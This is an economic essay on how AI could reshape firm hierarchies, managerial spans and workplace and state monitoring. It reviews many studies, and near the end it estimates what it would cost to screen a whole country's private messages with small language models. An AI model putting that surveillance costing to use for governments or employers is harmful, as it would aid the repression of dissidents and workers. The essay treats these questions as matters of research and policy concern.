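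Farach assumes the size of the floor, and the closest evidence on it comes from AI models, not managers. In a test by Pan and colleagues that Farach cites, models chose between ways of continuing software and research projects. They chose correctly 62 percent of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21 percent when it would emerge after substantial further work. Training and advice from earlier attempts improved the results, so the test is not evidence that the weakness is permanent. Farach suggests checking directly whether managers still spend as much time per subordinate on consequential decisions after AI has taken over the routine work.

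Floors could also differ between managers, and Farach's September 2026 version of the paper shows that this would greatly affect who gains. A manager who needs only 0.5 percent of their time for each subordinate's hard decisions could eventually supervise 200 people, while one who needs 2 percent could supervise 50. Under Farach's rule for sharing a team's output, which gives workers 65 percent, the first manager would eventually earn about two and a half times as much as the second. If all managers had the same floor, the pay gap between them would open as AI spread and then close again. Farach has now corrected an earlier version's claim that adding a floor would not change the general picture.

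### Who solves the difficult problems

Farach treats managers as decision-makers, but managers also answer questions. The economist Luis Garicano built a theory of hierarchies on this in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his theory, workers handle common problems and pass the rare, difficult ones up to somebody who knows more, so experts do not waste time on easy cases.

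A wider span of control can mean that decisions move up to managers or down to workers. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and solves half of them, and each question that reaches the manager takes a fifth of the manager's day. Each worker then uses a tenth of the manager's time, so the manager can supervise 10 workers. AI could double that number by halving the time needed to explain and answer a question, or by helping workers solve three-quarters of their problems, so that they ask half as often. The organisation chart would look the same either way. But workers who can get answers more easily have less reason to learn things for themselves, so more decisions move up to the manager, while workers who solve more of their own problems make more decisions locally.

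*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, 2025) extends this kind of model to AI, whose place in the hierarchy depends on how much it knows. If AI knows about as much as ordinary workers, it takes over routine work and people move into solving harder problems. If it knows about as much as managers, it takes over problem-solving and people move into routine work. In that second case, the human decisions that Farach places at the top of the firm would be among the first that AI takes over.

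The two models therefore differ on what limits a manager. As Farach notes, Ide and Talamàs keep the cost of communication fixed and change who knows what, while Farach assumes AI cuts the cost of each working relationship and treats the remaining cost as fixed. Which model is the better guide depends on why people keep the hard decisions. If they do so because they know more, their advantage lasts only until AI knows as much, but if they do so because somebody has to be responsible, better AI may not matter.

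Hydari and Muzaffar distinguish where work is done from where responsibility for it lies. An accountancy firm can have an outside AI agent read a client's invoices, because mistakes are easy to spot and the supplier can accept the blame, but it cannot outsource the signature on the audit. Where work is hard to check or responsibility is hard to transfer, they expect one organisation to keep the evidence, review and sign-off together, even if outsiders do the rest. This limits the shrinking of firms that Klein and Wieczorek predict and gives firms a reason to keep some people.

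Informal instructions to AI agents create a further burden. A manager might tell an agent in plain English to approve refunds below £50, and colleagues might give similar instructions to other agents. Before long the company has hundreds of rules that nobody owns, tests or compares with its official policy. Hydari and Muzaffar call this *rule debt*. The company is still responsible for the refunds, so somebody eventually has to find and reconcile the rules. Companies that use AI to avoid supervision may therefore be postponing some of that work.

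Requiring a signature does not guarantee that the signer exercises judgement. An auditor who spends ten hours on each client can sign off 200 in a working year of 2,000 hours. One who spends ten minutes per client reading an AI system's conclusions can sign off 12,000. Both comply with a law that requires only a signature. Holding people responsible for decisions keeps the minimum number of staff high only where courts, regulators or clients punish them for approving what they did not examine.

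### How fast organisations change

Some researchers doubt that organisations will change as fast as AI does. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of that change. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but trials on patients still take years. They do not regard such limits as permanent, and ask how regulators could test drugs faster without giving up safety. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

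The same reasoning applies to control. Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that could run all its stores from head office. The chain still has to renegotiate contracts, replace the managers who ran the stores, and find out which of them had knowledge the software lacks. This argument is about speed, so the economy could still end up highly centralised. It also applies to companies that want to replace their departments with outside suppliers. Slow change matters politically because it gives voters, workers and courts longer to object.

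Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When their project had the best AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. Much of senior managers' work is also open-ended. For example, there is no known correct answer against which to check a decision to enter a new market, and the results appear years later, when they are hard to separate from the effects of other events.

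Google concluded in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) that AI had not significantly accelerated its AI research from end to end. Some parts of the work were becoming automatic, but people remained involved. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, a Decrypt article on the findings.

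This is the sort of human involvement Farach has in mind, but the 88 percent figure counts the changes that involve a person, while the floor depends on how long the person spends on them. If the other 12 percent of changes had needed as much attention as the rest, removing people from them would let each engineer handle only about 14 percent more changes. If engineers now spent five minutes on a change that used to take them a day, they could handle many times more, and the figure would still be 88 percent. Many code changes are also trivial, so a high figure might reflect company rules or habit more than a need for judgement.

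### The reply that the floor will fall

People who expect a few leaders to run very large organisations answer that today's need for people is temporary. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people's remaining advantages over AI to shrink, and Patel imagines AI copies replacing every middle manager at Google. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, already uses AI to follow the development of the company's models and its internal discussions, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. This lowers the routine cost of monitoring but not its minimum cost. Pichai still thought in October 2026 that AI was far from improving itself without people.

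Others at the same company sound more confident. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, credited its faster progress to AI systems that help develop their successors. But he also said human oversight would remain essential, especially as the systems became more complex and the risks grew. If so, AI could take over some decisions while giving people new ones to make.

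The strongest evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from an investigation of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR, which the commentator thezvi discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.) METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot judge that conclusion.

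Faster progress at one company shows that any floor based on what AI cannot yet do may not last long. But the floor would have to fall a long way before a few people could run everything. At a floor of 2 percent, each subordinate takes 40 hours of a manager's 2,000-hour year. For a leader and 25 managers to run an organisation of a million, each subordinate could take only about three minutes a year, so the floor would have to halve nearly ten times. That would take about five years if it halved every six months, and nearly half a century if it halved every five years. A floor that came from law or from people's insistence on a human judge would fall only when people changed their minds.

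Reducing those 40 hours to three minutes would also change what the leader controls. AI managers, rather than the leader or other people, would make most of the consequential decisions. The organisation would do what the leader wanted only if those managers decided as the leader would have. The leader could check their decisions, which takes time and brings back part of the floor, or could have another AI system check them, but would then rely on that system instead.

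## What firms that adopted information technology and AI show

Companies have been making information easier to collect and move for about half a century, and economists have studied whether this has made them larger, flatter or more centralised. The rival accounts of AI make different predictions about this.

| Account | Size of firms | Layers of management | Who makes the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
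| Loyal AI copies remove the limit on size | Far larger | Almost no human managers | The leader |
| AI moves local knowledge to the centre | Larger, with a few firms dominating each industry | Probably fewer | Headquarters |
| AI makes outside suppliers cheaper to use | Smaller in many fields, at least in headcount | Fewer | Many specialist firms |
| Some decisions still need a person | No clear prediction | Fewer, down to a minimum | Human managers, on consequential matters |

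All four accounts predict fewer layers of management, so finding fewer layers does little to distinguish between them. Evidence on firm size and on who makes decisions is more useful.

### Two retailers that moved decisions to headquarters

In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built software that forecast how many customers each shop would have through the day. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how the software told shop managers when to mix dough, when to bake, which varieties to promote, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The managers' job was to carry out the plan, and Debbi Fields, who co-founded the company, said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level."

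Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. From 1987 it linked its stores to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, through the largest private satellite network in the United States at the time, so headquarters could see each product's sales as they happened. By 1991 a system called Retail Link was writing restocking orders for each store automatically. Staff at headquarters chose what each store would sell and in what quantities, and negotiated with the manufacturers.

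Walmart already owned its stores, so the authority to make decisions moved without any change of ownership. Retail Link also gave suppliers live sales data, which made them easier to deal with. Walmart could therefore tighten its control over its stores while still buying goods from other companies.

Neither company needed modern AI to do this, perhaps because selling biscuits and groceries is fairly predictable work. The cases show that when information costs little to collect, head offices can take decisions away from local managers. They don't show how often this happens, because writers tend to choose striking examples and give less attention to chains that tried central control and gave it up.

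### Larger firms and more concentrated sales

*Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang, 2023) reports that Walmart's share of its market grew from 9 percent in 1987 to about 30 percent around 2000. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the share of sales going to the four largest firms in American retailing rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, reports that the average across retail industries rose from 30 percent in the 1990s to above 40 percent in the 2010s. Because this is an average, it doesn't mean that four companies make 40 percent of all retail sales.

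National figures like these can rise without leaving shoppers less choice. Suppose ten towns each have four independent shops of equal size. The four largest firms have 10 percent of sales. If the same four chains replace the independent shops in every town, that share rises to 100 percent, though each town still has four shops. Smith and Ocampo, cited by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, attribute most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 to retailers expanding into new places.

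The figures also don't show who makes the decisions. In the example, forty shop owners used to choose what to stock. After the takeover, four head offices might choose, or the chains might leave the choice to forty shop managers. Sales would be equally concentrated either way. Rising concentration therefore supports the prediction that firms will grow, but not the prediction that headquarters will make more of the decisions.

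Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang tested whether information technology (IT) caused the growth, using US Census Bureau data on a representative sample of American firms. Firms that invested more in IT had more employees and higher sales, and the effect was stronger for sales. They call this "scale without mass". For example, if a firm's sales rose by 50 percent and its staff by 20 percent, sales per employee would rise by 25 percent, and at unchanged wages payroll would fall from, say, 30 to 24 percent of revenue. Large firms benefited most, apparently because IT let them copy a good way of working to more sites, towns and industries. In 2002, for instance, the pharmacy chain CVS found that a problem in how it filled prescriptions was driving customers away, and used IT to introduce a fix in its 4,000 pharmacies.

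Growing firms may simply have more money to spend on computers. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang therefore looked at changes within firms over long periods. They also used the share of workers in sedentary jobs to predict IT spending, since desk work is easier to computerise. If this share affects a firm's size only through IT, it can be used to estimate the effect of IT itself. Both methods gave results in the same direction, and the economists concluded that IT probably caused the growth. However, firms with many desk workers may grow for other reasons, such as rising demand for financial services, which weakens the second method. In a revised version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues confirmed the main pattern in a panel of about 5,000 firms.

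Research on an earlier period had found the opposite. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994), which Brynjolfsson also co-wrote, compared IT investment with four measures of firm size across industries from 1976 to 1989 and found that heavier investment was associated with smaller firms. In 1999 Lorin Hitt studied 549 large public firms and found that those using more IT produced less in-house and bought more from outside.

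One explanation for the conflicting findings on IT and firm size is that the technology changed. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang suggest that company-wide software later made big firms cheaper to coordinate, and that firms needed years to reorganise around their computers. The findings may also differ because some studies use data on industries and others use data on firms. Suppose an industry has ten firms of 100 people. Two invest heavily in IT and grow to 150, and ten new firms with ten people each enter the industry. The average firm size falls from 100 people to 60, although no existing firm got smaller. Industry data would then link IT to smaller firms, even though firm data would show that the firms investing in it grew.

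IT has therefore been associated with both smaller and larger firms, as one would expect from Coase's remark about the telephone. The more recent evidence points to larger firms, which goes against the prediction that cheaper information shrinks the average firm but fits well with the weaker claim that large firms will need fewer people per unit sold.

Concentration may also have causes other than IT. Bessen (2017), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, attributes much of the rise in concentration in American industries since 1980 to proprietary IT, systems that rivals cannot simply buy. But concentration was already rising in manufacturing and mining before 1970. Investors have also bought small businesses such as opticians and car washes and combined them into chains. These "add-on" purchases made up 43 percent of private-equity buyouts in 2002 and almost 72 percent in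 2020.

### Technologies that move decisions up or down

In *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization* (2013), Bloom, Garicano and colleagues interviewed plant managers at American and European manufacturing firms to measure who makes decisions. They asked how much the managers could invest without head office approval, how much say they had over hiring, new products and marketing, and whether production workers could set their own pace and choose their tasks. They then matched the answers with data on each firm's software.

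The study tested Garicano's theory that decisions move down an organisation when workers can find answers more easily, and up when they can ask their superiors more easily. Bloom and colleagues give the example of a nurse who can now use IT to diagnose complaints that once needed a doctor. An ambassador once had to decide questions of war and peace alone, but can now ask the government at home.

*Enterprise resource planning* (ERP) software brings a company's data on orders, stocks, deliveries and finances into one system, which makes answers easier to find. Plant managers in firms with ERP had more authority, by about 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants typically differ), enough to move a plant from the middle of a ranking of 100 plants up seven or eight places. Intranets, which make it easier to ask others for answers, were associated with a fall of almost the same size.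 A typical firm that installed both would see hardly any change in its managers' authority.

The same pattern appeared on the factory floor, though less clearly. Where workers had software for designing parts and controlling machines, they made more decisions, and each plant manager directly supervised more people. Workers tended to have less authority where intranets were in use, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

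The link between ERP and plant managers' authority could run the other way if firms that already trusted their managers bought ERP to help them. To address this, Bloom and colleagues used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP supplier is based, because firms nearby were more likely to have adopted the software. For intranets, they used differences in telecoms prices caused by national regulation. Both methods strengthened the results, though firms near Walldorf may be alike in other ways. If the technologies had mainly helped head office check on its managers, both ERP and intranets should have reduced managers' authority, but ERP did not.

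These results only partly support the prediction that decisions move to headquarters when information is easier to get. They also show that a firm can grow and delegate more at the same time, since ERP is one of the systems that Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang credit with making large firms easier to run. Modern AI can do the work of both technologies. It can answer a plant manager's questions and summarise the plant's records for headquarters, so its effect on who makes decisions may depend on how a company uses it.

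### Hierarchies at firms that invested in AI

Two studies have examined what happened to management in firms that invested in AI before AI agents came into wide use. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,218 American public firms outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. The researchers used online CVs to count each firm's AI specialists and sort its other staff by seniority.

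Firms that added more AI specialists shifted toward junior staff. The typical difference between firms in how much they added was only about a quarter of a percentage point of the workforce, or 25 extra specialists in a company of 10,000 people. That difference was associated with about 160 more people in junior roles, 80 fewer in middle management and 80 fewer in senior positions.

Twenty-five specialists are unlikely to have replaced 160 managers by themselves. Firms more likely hired them as part of a wider reorganisation, which may have reduced the number of managers for other reasons. The share of middle managers in the average firm also rose by about 4.3 percentage points over the period, so firms investing in AI often became flatter only in the sense that they added middle managers more slowly than others.

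Firms that invested in AI also had more staff with doctorates, and more with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, before they invested. When Babina and colleagues controlled for the firms' size, finances, industry and location in 2010, the results hardly changed. These controls cannot account for later changes, such as the arrival of a chief executive who wanted both more data scientists and fewer managers.

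Columbia Business School's *Hiring Boost* (2020) reports research by four economists who found that companies hiring more AI staff saw sales, market share and employment all rise. AI in this period seems to have helped firms grow through new products, and there is little sign that it let leaders manage without people.

*Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) estimated the number of layers in 3,128 American public firms between 2016 and 2023. It inferred the layers from people's job changes. If many analysts become associates and few associates become analysts, associates rank higher. Jobs belong to the same layer if moves between them are mostly sideways. The average firm had about ten layers.

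Only 1,491 of these firms had the data needed to test the effect of AI. Ewens and Giroud compared each firm with itself over time and found that when the share of its job advertisements mentioning AI skills rose by one percentage point, its number of layers fell by about 0.6 percent. At that rate, a firm with ten layers would lose one if the share rose by about 17 points. The estimate is also imprecise and does not rule out zero effect at the usual 95 percent level. Ewens and Giroud say the test lacks statistical power, partly because a firm's number of layers changes little from year to year.

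These layers probably include steps on a career ladder as well as levels of command. The median firm had eight layers and about 700 employees, so if each layer reported to the one above, the average manager would supervise fewer than three people, which seems too few. A company that merged two grades of analyst could therefore look flatter even though everybody still had the same boss.

Demand and competition also change hierarchies. Drug companies had about 4 percent more layers after the Covid-19 pandemic, relative to other firms, as demand for their products rose. Ewens and Giroud also found that firms facing greater competitive threats adopt flatter hierarchies. American companies were removing layers well before modern AI, and Maria Guadalupe and Julie Wulf attribute part of that trend to competition from imports.

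The two studies also do not observe who makes decisions, which can move either up or down when a company removes managers. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* distinguishes tools that help managers supervise more people from tools that leave people needing less supervision. It predicts that software for sharing tasks and messages within teams will mainly reduce the need for supervision, and so reduce the number of managers and spread decisions more widely.

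Babina and colleagues' results are weak evidence of delegation. At firms that invested in AI, the share of staff without a degree also fell, by about seven percentage points for the same 25 extra specialists per 10,000 employees. Educated junior staff may be able to solve more problems without asking a manager. But a company could also hire graduates to run a system that takes decisions away from everybody else.

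The two studies do little to test Farach's idea that human judgement sets a minimum number of managers, because neither measures how many people each manager supervises. They also measure AI by the specialists a firm employs or advertises for, so a firm that bought an AI service for all its staff could count as having no AI.

### AI agents and very small firms

Recent reports on AI agents describe more dramatic changes. *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025) names Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey among companies that were removing layers of middle management, merging departments or using agents for routine work. About 41 percent of employees said their companies had cut management layers in the previous year, according to a figure from the consultancy Korn Ferry cited in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026). Neither the examples nor the figure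 shows how many of these companies would have made the cuts without AI. Companies also cut managers to save money after hiring too many, and executives may prefer to attribute those cuts to AI.

The other prominent idea is that AI will let tiny companies earn enormous revenues. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has predicted "one-person, billion-dollar" companies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig compare this forecast with Project Vend, a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let an AI model make the main decisions for a small shop. The shop did not make a profit, and the model made some comically bad choices. Models have improved a lot since then, so the experiment is weak evidence of what an AI shopkeeper could do now.

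The studies of AI and hierarchy could not have detected tiny private firms, because they cover only firms listed on the stock market. This is a serious gap, since the argument that AI will favour small specialists is mostly about new private firms. Press stories cannot fill it because journalists write about the few tiny firms that succeed. If a million people started tiny firms and one in 10,000 earned a fortune, there would be 100 success stories and 999,900 firms that nobody had heard of.

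Even a reliable count of small firms would not show whether they can now compete with large ones, because a company of five people directing many AI agents is small only in headcount. To find out, researchers would need to know how much of its work such a company buys from independent businesses and whether it could easily change suppliers.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest future research on whether firms centralise authority after adopting AI. A large chain could answer much of this question by giving AI agents to some randomly chosen branches and recording who then decides on stock, prices and staffing. Choosing branches at random would avoid the problem that firms that adopt AI already differ from those that don't. The trial would show how agents change who makes decisions within one company, but not whether that company would outgrow its rivals.

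## How far AI cheapens watching and punishing people

A firm's size and number of management layers are only indirect evidence of what control costs. Economists have also measured monitoring directly, mostly in workplaces, where employers began replacing supervisors with sensors and software in the 1980s. Governments are harder to study, but their monitoring matters more for power concentration.

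### Trucks that record how people drive them

In the mid-1980s an American trucking company knew little about a truck on the road except whether it arrived on time. Drivers could speed, which wore out the engine, and then take a long break. One remedy was to let drivers own their trucks, so they paid for the wear themselves. But an owner could refuse the return load the company's dispatcher had found, or hold out for more money.

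Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, studied how truck ownership changed when monitoring drivers became cheap. By 1992 a trip recorder, which logged a truck's speed, braking and fuel use, cost about $500. A system that also reported the truck's location and carried messages cost $3,000 to $4,000. Census surveys covered 19,308 trucks in 1987, when hardly any had either device, and 35,204 in 1992. Over those five years the share of trucks owned by their drivers fell from 14.6 to 10.1 percent.

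Baker and Hubbard grouped the trucks by state, cargo, trailer and distance to estimate how much of this the computers caused. Driver ownership fell most in the groups that adopted the most computers, especially on long hauls, where drivers had the most freedom. The computers accounted for a quarter to a half of the fall, depending on the method. They were also associated with better fuel economy, and the gain was larger for company drivers than for owners, who already had a reason to drive carefully. A simpler calculation across all the groups gave an effect close to zero, but nearly half the groups had no driver-owners in either year, so ownership could not fall there.

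Cheaper monitoring therefore turned some independent contractors into employees and made firms larger, while better coordination had the opposite effect. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003) examined whether companies with goods to move used their own trucks or hired a carrier. Onboard computer features that monitored drivers shifted work in-house, while features that helped allocate trucks shifted it to outside carriers.

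### Software that does a supervisor's work

*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to do some or all of a manager's tasks, such as drawing up rotas, timing work or scoring staff. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 middle managers for *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* In the United States, 90 percent of managers said that their firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan. Many of these tools involve no AI, and a firm counts as an adopter even if it only records working hours electronically.

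Workers report much less monitoring and algorithmic management than managers do. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), software monitors the hours of 37 percent of workers in the European Union, and cameras monitor the activities of 14 percent. Software sets the schedules of 24 percent and allocates tasks to 21 percent. Only 2 percent work under strong forms of both monitoring and algorithmic management. The two surveys are compatible, because a firm of 100 people that uses software to schedule five cleaners counts as an adopter in the managers' survey but adds only five people to the workers' survey.

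Freelancers on online platforms are under closer watch. In a European survey, three-quarters reported constant time tracking and half reported screen surveillance, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026). Employers use software more often to watch workers than to punish them. In the four European countries that the OECD covered, 67 percent of managers said their firms had monitoring tools and 35 percent said they had evaluation tools. Across all six countries, 23 percent reported software that rewards good work and 14 percent reported software that penalises poor work.

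### What monitoring does to the work

AI has made judging some kinds of work very cheap. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 208 people each wrote captions for 20 pictures. Three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each to grade the captions and cost $6,480. OpenAI's model GPT-4o graded them for $11.67.

But people wrote differently for ChatGPT. About half of the writers knew it would judge them, and the others expected a person. Those writing for ChatGPT produced longer captions, 251 characters on average against 229, and spent less time on each. At any given length their captions were worse, whether a person or an AI graded them. They were also about twice as likely to get outside help, judging by how often they pasted in text. The loss of quality was modest, at 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation, and may change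 as people learn what AI graders reward.

Monitoring can also drive people away. *Money or Monitoring* (2025) reports a trial at a Chinese maker of electric cars, where managers, engineers and inspectors already visited each workstation about 11 times a week. An inspector was to visit randomly chosen workstations one more time a week for six weeks and rate each worker on a form. The monthly scores that team managers gave these workers rose by about 3 points, from an average of 81. Their hours did not change, but they were 12.5 percent less likely to be with the company at the end of the year. Recruiting and training replacements cost more than the better work was worth. Workers given a one-off bonus of about half a month's pay stayed longer and worked more hours, but their scores did not improve.

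The team managers also recorded the visits, so they could have known which workers were getting extra attention, and this may have influenced the scores. The monitors were people, whereas software could make each check almost free. But software would not reduce the cost of replacing workers who resent being checked.

Most studies find little gain in output from monitoring workers. *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* (Kala and Lyons, 2025), a randomised trial in an online labour market, found that digital surveillance made no significant difference to output on average. Output fell when employers did not cite the worker's own performance as the reason for using or dropping surveillance. An analysis published by Daniel Ravid in 2022, described in Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, combined studies of more than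 23,000 people and found no correlation between the amount of monitoring and performance, though monitoring tended to increase stress.

One explanation is that people improve what the device measures and neglect the rest. A 2020 study, also reported by Scientific American, found that electronically monitored truck drivers broke the limit on driving hours less often but crashed more. The trip recorders that Baker and Hubbard studied may have worked better because they measured speed and braking, which were close to what the companies cared about.

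Some results favour algorithmic managers over human ones. Warehouse workers who believed that an algorithm had set their workload were 17.9 percent more productive on average than those who believed a manager had, according to UCLA Anderson Review. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports that workers managed by AI accepted lower pay without losing motivation. Workers' responses also depend on the kind of control. Among Chinese gig workers, tracking and restrictions increased the intention to quit while standard guidance reduced it, according to KeAi's *Online platform algorithmic control and gig workers’ turnover intention in China* (2026). Intending to quit is weaker evidence than the actual departures at the car plant.

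Replacing a supervisor's judgement with software can also cause delays. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes an experiment in Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which either managers or an algorithm drew up each analyst's list of cases. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, apparently because managers had been using their discretion to match cases with analysts. Suggesting a completion date for a case raised the share by about 4 points.

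How much freedom workers lose to monitoring seems to depend on where they live. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026) links some forms of monitoring and algorithmic management to less autonomy and more intense work, but almost only in Central and Eastern Europe. It attributes the difference to labour institutions. In the United States, about 38 percent of union members have a contract with at least one clause on automated management or surveillance, according to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). The most common clause requires employers to tell workers about it.

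### Cameras and protest in China

Citizens cannot leave a country as easily as car workers can quit a job, so a government can watch people more closely than an employer can before it suffers consequences. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese authorities prevent protest. Their data include 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

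Police departments bought more facial recognition after local unrest, mostly in the following quarter. It is harder to tell whether the technology reduced protests, because the places that buy it are the ones that expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much good weather increased protests in places with more and less police facial recognition. For example, if fine weather usually brings ten extra protests but only six where police already have many facial recognition cameras, the cameras may have prevented four. The researchers found a pattern of this kind. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, so the result probably does not just reflect the wealth or technical skill of the places that buy AI.

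Police departments that had bought more of the technology later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. Demand for political control can also improve the technology used for it. Within two years of its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm was producing about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, including some for ordinary commercial customers.

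Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their unrest data come from a database of news reports, so if well-equipped police are better at keeping protests out of the news, part of the measured effect would be on reporting rather than on the protests themselves.

Xu Xu's *To Repress or To Co-opt?* (2021) explains how better information can change how a government spends its money. A ruler who cannot identify committed opponents has to keep everybody fairly content. Suppose a county of 100,000 people has 200 determined activists. Spending £50 per person on services, so that nobody joins them, costs £5 million. If the police know who the activists are, watching and jailing them at £10,000 each costs £2 million.

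Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a programme that gave Chinese police digital surveillance systems and reached different counties at different times, by comparing changes in counties with and without the system. Surveillance increased both public security spending and arrests of political activists, while the provision of public services fell. So cheaper monitoring does not necessarily shrink the security budget. The police in Beraja and colleagues' study hired fewer people, but a government that can find more opponents may also pay to pursue more of them.

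### The price of reading everybody's messages

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, shows how many people close monitoring took when it relied almost entirely on human labour. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and, by the usual estimate, about 189,000 informants, in a country of about 16.4 million. That is one staff member for every 180 residents, or one for every 59 if informants are included. Some historians think it had far fewer informants.

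A language model could do part of this work for very little money. If each of 16.4 million residents sent 50 messages a day of 20 words each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need four minutes to read one resident's messages for a day. Reading everybody's messages would take about 227,000 people working 220 eight-hour days a year, two and a half times the Stasi's full-time staff.

The table compares three ways of reading messages. The first uses people paid $40 an hour, the rate that Almog and colleagues' figures imply for their graduate students. The second uses GPT-4o at about 0.28 cents a message, which is what they paid for it to judge each caption. This is a high estimate for a short message, because the model looked at a picture each time and judged three qualities separately.

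The last has a small model read each person's text for the day. Models process text in *tokens*, pieces averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so 1,000 words come to about 1,350 tokens. Instructions bring the input to 2,000 tokens, and the model produces 500 tokens of reasoning and verdict. When OpenAI released GPT-5 nano in August 2025, it charged $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the model costs 0.03 cents per person per day.

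| Reader | Cost per resident per year | Cost for 16.4 million residents per year |
|---|---|---|
| People at $40 an hour | $973 | $16 billion |
| GPT-4o, one message at a time, at its cost in the 2024 experiment | $51 | $840 million |
| GPT-5 nano, one day at a time, at its 2025 launch price | $0.11 | $1.8 million |

These figures leave out the cost of storage, engineers and, above all, getting hold of the messages. A government would have to force companies to hand them over, and break into phones where the messages are encrypted. The Stasi's informants also heard what people said in kitchens and canteens, and could befriend someone to learn more.

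People also have to act on what the model finds. Suppose that one resident in 10,000 is organising a protest, and that each day the model spots 90 percent of these organisers but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other residents. It would flag about 1,500 organisers and 16,400 other people a day. If an officer spent an hour on each, the state would need about 3,700 officers, roughly 4 percent of the Stasi's full-time staff. The saving would still be very large, but nearly all of the remaining cost would be for staff.

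### Language models already in use

Public evidence of governments using language models in this way is patchy. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with sales material and code for a surveillance tool. The users said it would collect social media posts about protests in the West and report on them to the Chinese security services. In October 2025 OpenAI described another user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted help with a proposal to check the travel bookings of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, against police records.

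In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked set of 133,000 examples for teaching a language model to flag politically sensitive writing in Chinese, including complaints about corrupt local police. The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was training a model on intercepted Palestinian calls and messages so that officers could ask it about particular people. According to Axios, the US State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas.

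These reports describe sales pitches, training data and plans. They show that officials want such systems, but not how many people a model now watches or how often it picks out the right ones.

### When frightened people hide what they think

*The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, by the political scientist Eddie Yang, argues that punishing dissent makes it harder for AI to detect. A system that looks for dissent has to learn from examples, and people who hide their views to avoid punishment leave few honest ones. Suppose that people who are angry about a food shortage write only that the queue was long, because anything stronger brings a visit from the police. A model trained on their posts has little chance to learn to recognise anger about food.

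Yang tested the idea with data on censorship in China. The more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurately AI decided what to censor. Accuracy fell further in crises, when people began to say what they thought, and more data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem.

In *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI could give autocrats a distorted picture that nobody around them dares to correct. For example, if the police search one district more than others, they will find more offences there, and a model trained on arrests will send them back to it. A free press or an opposition party might expose the mistake.

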